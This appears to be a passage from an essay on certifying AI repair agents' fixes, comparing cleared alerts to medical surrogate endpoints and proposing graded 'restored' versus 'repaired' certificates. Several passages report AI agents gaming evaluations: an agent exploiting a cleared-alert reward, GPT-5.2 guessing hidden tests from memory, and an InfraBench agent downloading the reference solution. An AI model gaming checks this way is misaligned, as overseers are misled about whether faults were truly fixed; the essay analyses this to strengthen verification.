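The comparison also has to measure the right outcome. If the company counts only cleared alerts, restarting the order service will look very effective. Tracking both groups for a month would show how often the faults came back.

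### Suppressed heartbeats and deaths

Clinical trials have the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements used in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Surrogates make trials shorter, smaller and cheaper. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

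In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a plausible surrogate failed. Heart attack survivors who have extra beats starting in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, face a higher risk of sudden death. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths. The trial tested three such drugs: encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

The researchers first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and recorded their heartbeats. In 1,727 of them (75%), a drug suppressed the extra beats. For the main part of the trial, the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to a drug or a placebo, so every participant had already responded to treatment on the surrogate measure.

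According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%), over an average follow-up of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs (95% interval 1.6 to 4.5). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

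A trial that measured only heartbeats would have counted the drugs as a success. Counting deaths without a placebo group might not have exposed the harm either, because some heart attack survivors die whatever treatment they receive. Researchers needed both the death counts and the placebo group to find that the drugs were killing patients.

### What a valid surrogate requires

In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate. Let *T* be the time at which the true outcome occurs, such as death, and let λ_*T* be the rate at which it occurs at time *t* among people who haven't yet had it. *S*(*t*) is the history of the surrogate up to that time, and *x* is the treatment. The criterion is

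$$\lambda_T\big(t;\,S(t),\,x\big)=\lambda_T\big(t;\,S(t)\big)$$

People with the same surrogate history must have the same rate of the true outcome, whichever treatment they received. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome. If both conditions hold, any effect of the treatment on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate.

If fewer extra heartbeats really meant a lower risk of death, suppressing them can't have met this criterion. Had it done so, the drugs would have reduced deaths, but deaths rose. The drugs probably affected survival in a way that the record of extra beats didn't capture. Prentice warns about treatments that affect mortality through pathways that bypass the surrogate, such as life-threatening side effects.

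In the order service, response time fails the criterion when we compare a restart with a patch. Both produce the same half-hour of fast responses, but only the restarted service will slow down again ten hours later. Prentice suggests that adding measurements can sometimes make a failed surrogate valid. Adding memory growth would help here, because two services with the same memory growth should have about the same risk of slowing down, whatever the agent did to them. The surrogate would still not detect lost orders, since they affect neither response time nor memory growth.

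Prentice also argues that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. A measure based on blood pressure may work for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a cleared alert might be a good sign that engineers' patches have worked but a poor sign that an agent's fixes have, if the agent mostly restarts things. A company should therefore revalidate its signal when the agent gains a new type of action.

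According to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, a single trial usually has too few patients to verify Prentice's criterion. This is one reason statisticians began to combine several trials. They estimate each treatment's effect on the surrogate and on the true outcome, then check whether the first predicts the second. That check is more useful than correlating the two measures in individual patients, because it tests whether a treatment that improves the surrogate also improves the outcome.

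A surrogate that meets the criterion may still not cause the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the two may share causes, which can make the link between them misleading. For live services, traffic could be such a cause. Light traffic clears alerts and also delays the return of many faults, so cleared alerts will be correlated with delayed faults even if the agent's actions do nothing.

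A company could apply the multi-trial method by treating each type of action on each service as a small trial. For restarts, rollbacks, configuration changes and patches, it would estimate the effect on alerts in the first half-hour and on recurrence over the next month, each against a comparison group. If restarts clear as many alerts as patches but prevent far fewer recurrences, the company can't use cleared alerts to certify repairs across both types of action. This method requires many incidents for each type of action, so it is realistic only for large operators or for vendors that can combine data from many customers.

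Manyara and colleagues recommend that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome consider collecting the true outcome too, partly because small, short trials provide little information about harms. They also recommend telling participants that a trial uses a surrogate, but they couldn't find a published trial report that did this well, so they adapted an example from a trial protocol. Companies could easily do something similar by stating next to each "resolved" label which signal justified it and how long anyone monitored the result.

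### Where the medical analogy fails

Unlike a drug, an agent can change in response to the measurement used to evaluate it. If a company trains its agent using cleared alerts as the reward, the agent may find ways to clear them that the validation study didn't cover. The results of a surrogate study in medicine can also go out of date when new drugs arrive, but a repair agent's behaviour can change with each training run.

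The true outcome of a repair is also harder to define than death, which is unambiguous and which hospitals record. A software fault can return with different symptoms, or someone may replace the faulty service before it fails again. Two auditors might reasonably disagree about whether a new incident has the same cause as an old one.

In other ways, software is much easier to test than medicine. An engineer can copy a service, apply the fix to one copy, and send both copies the same traffic, whereas a doctor who treats a patient can't observe what would have happened to that patient without treatment. Engineers can also read the code to see whether the defect is gone, and many faults return within hours or days, while the heart trial took months. So a company often has less excuse than a medical researcher for relying on a weak signal.

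### Cost, and hidden checks that wear out

Thorough validation is worthwhile only if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. Suppose a reproducer costs $200 per incident and cuts the chance of a false pass from 24% to 4%. It pays for itself if a false pass costs more than $1,000 on average. That is likely for a payment system but not for an office printer, where a quick check and an occasional audit may be enough.

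Hidden checks also become less reliable the more often a company uses them, partly because their content leaks. OpenAI found GPT-5.2 using its memory of a real fix to guess what hidden tests would require, and one InfraBench agent downloaded the published reference solution. Fu and colleagues addressed this risk by injecting new faults into public applications and blocking agents from websites that host source code.

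A hidden check becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if nobody sees its content. Suppose a company tries 20 versions of an agent, each of which truly repairs 80% of incidents, and scores each version on 100 hidden incidents. If the errors are independent, the best version will score about 87% by luck alone. The company will probably keep that version and overestimate how well it works. If it keeps choosing versions this way with the same incidents, it will gradually select agents that suit those incidents in particular.

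A company can slow this down by reporting only an overall score, replacing the hidden incidents regularly, and reserving some for a single final test. But agents often need detailed feedback to improve a failed repair, and results from ImpossibleBench suggest that hiding tests makes honest work worse. A practical compromise is to let the agent use one set of checks while it works and to certify the fix with another.

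Checking whether the problem recurs in the live service stays reliable for longer, because new traffic keeps testing the fix in ways nobody planned. It can still be gamed, since scheduled restarts could hide the leak indefinitely. It also takes time, which is the most serious objection to strict validation.

### Restored now, repaired later

During an outage, a three-day test before anyone declares success is hard to justify if an incident has only one final status, because "resolved" then has to mean both that customers can use the service and that the fault is gone.

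Graded certification separates the two claims. The agent can restart the order service immediately, and within minutes the verifier can certify "service restored" if response times are normal and an outside test purchase succeeds. The ticket stays open, and the verifier certifies "repaired" only after the reproducer passes, memory stays level under normal traffic, the patch survives a restart, and someone has recovered the 40 orders. If the symptom returns, the verifier withdraws the certificate.

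The two labels would make a difference in many cases. In Incident-Arena, 990 of 3,000 trials passed the check on service but failed the check on durability, scope and data. If a company had only one label, it would have to either certify these as repairs or ignore that the service was working. With two, it could record the recovery and keep working on the remaining problems. Some of the 990 trials involved forbidden changes, though, which someone might need to undo at once even if customers were getting normal service.

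If engineers understand the fault well enough, the first certificate should have an expiry time. The memory graph shows that the order service will slow down about ten hours after a restart, so the "restored" certificate could expire after eight hours. By then, someone has to install a patch or schedule another restart. For a fault that nobody understands, the company can only set a review date.

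Graded certification won't help if managers count only the first label, because unrepaired incidents could accumulate while the headline figure still looks good. To prevent this, a company could publish the number and age of incidents that are restored but not repaired, and count a repair as complete only after the second certificate.

Some faults aren't worth repairing. If the company plans to replace the order service next month, restarting it every eight hours may be less work than finding the leak, as long as the restarts no longer lose orders. The team could then mark the ticket "mitigated, no repair planned" and record who accepted the risk and when to reconsider it.
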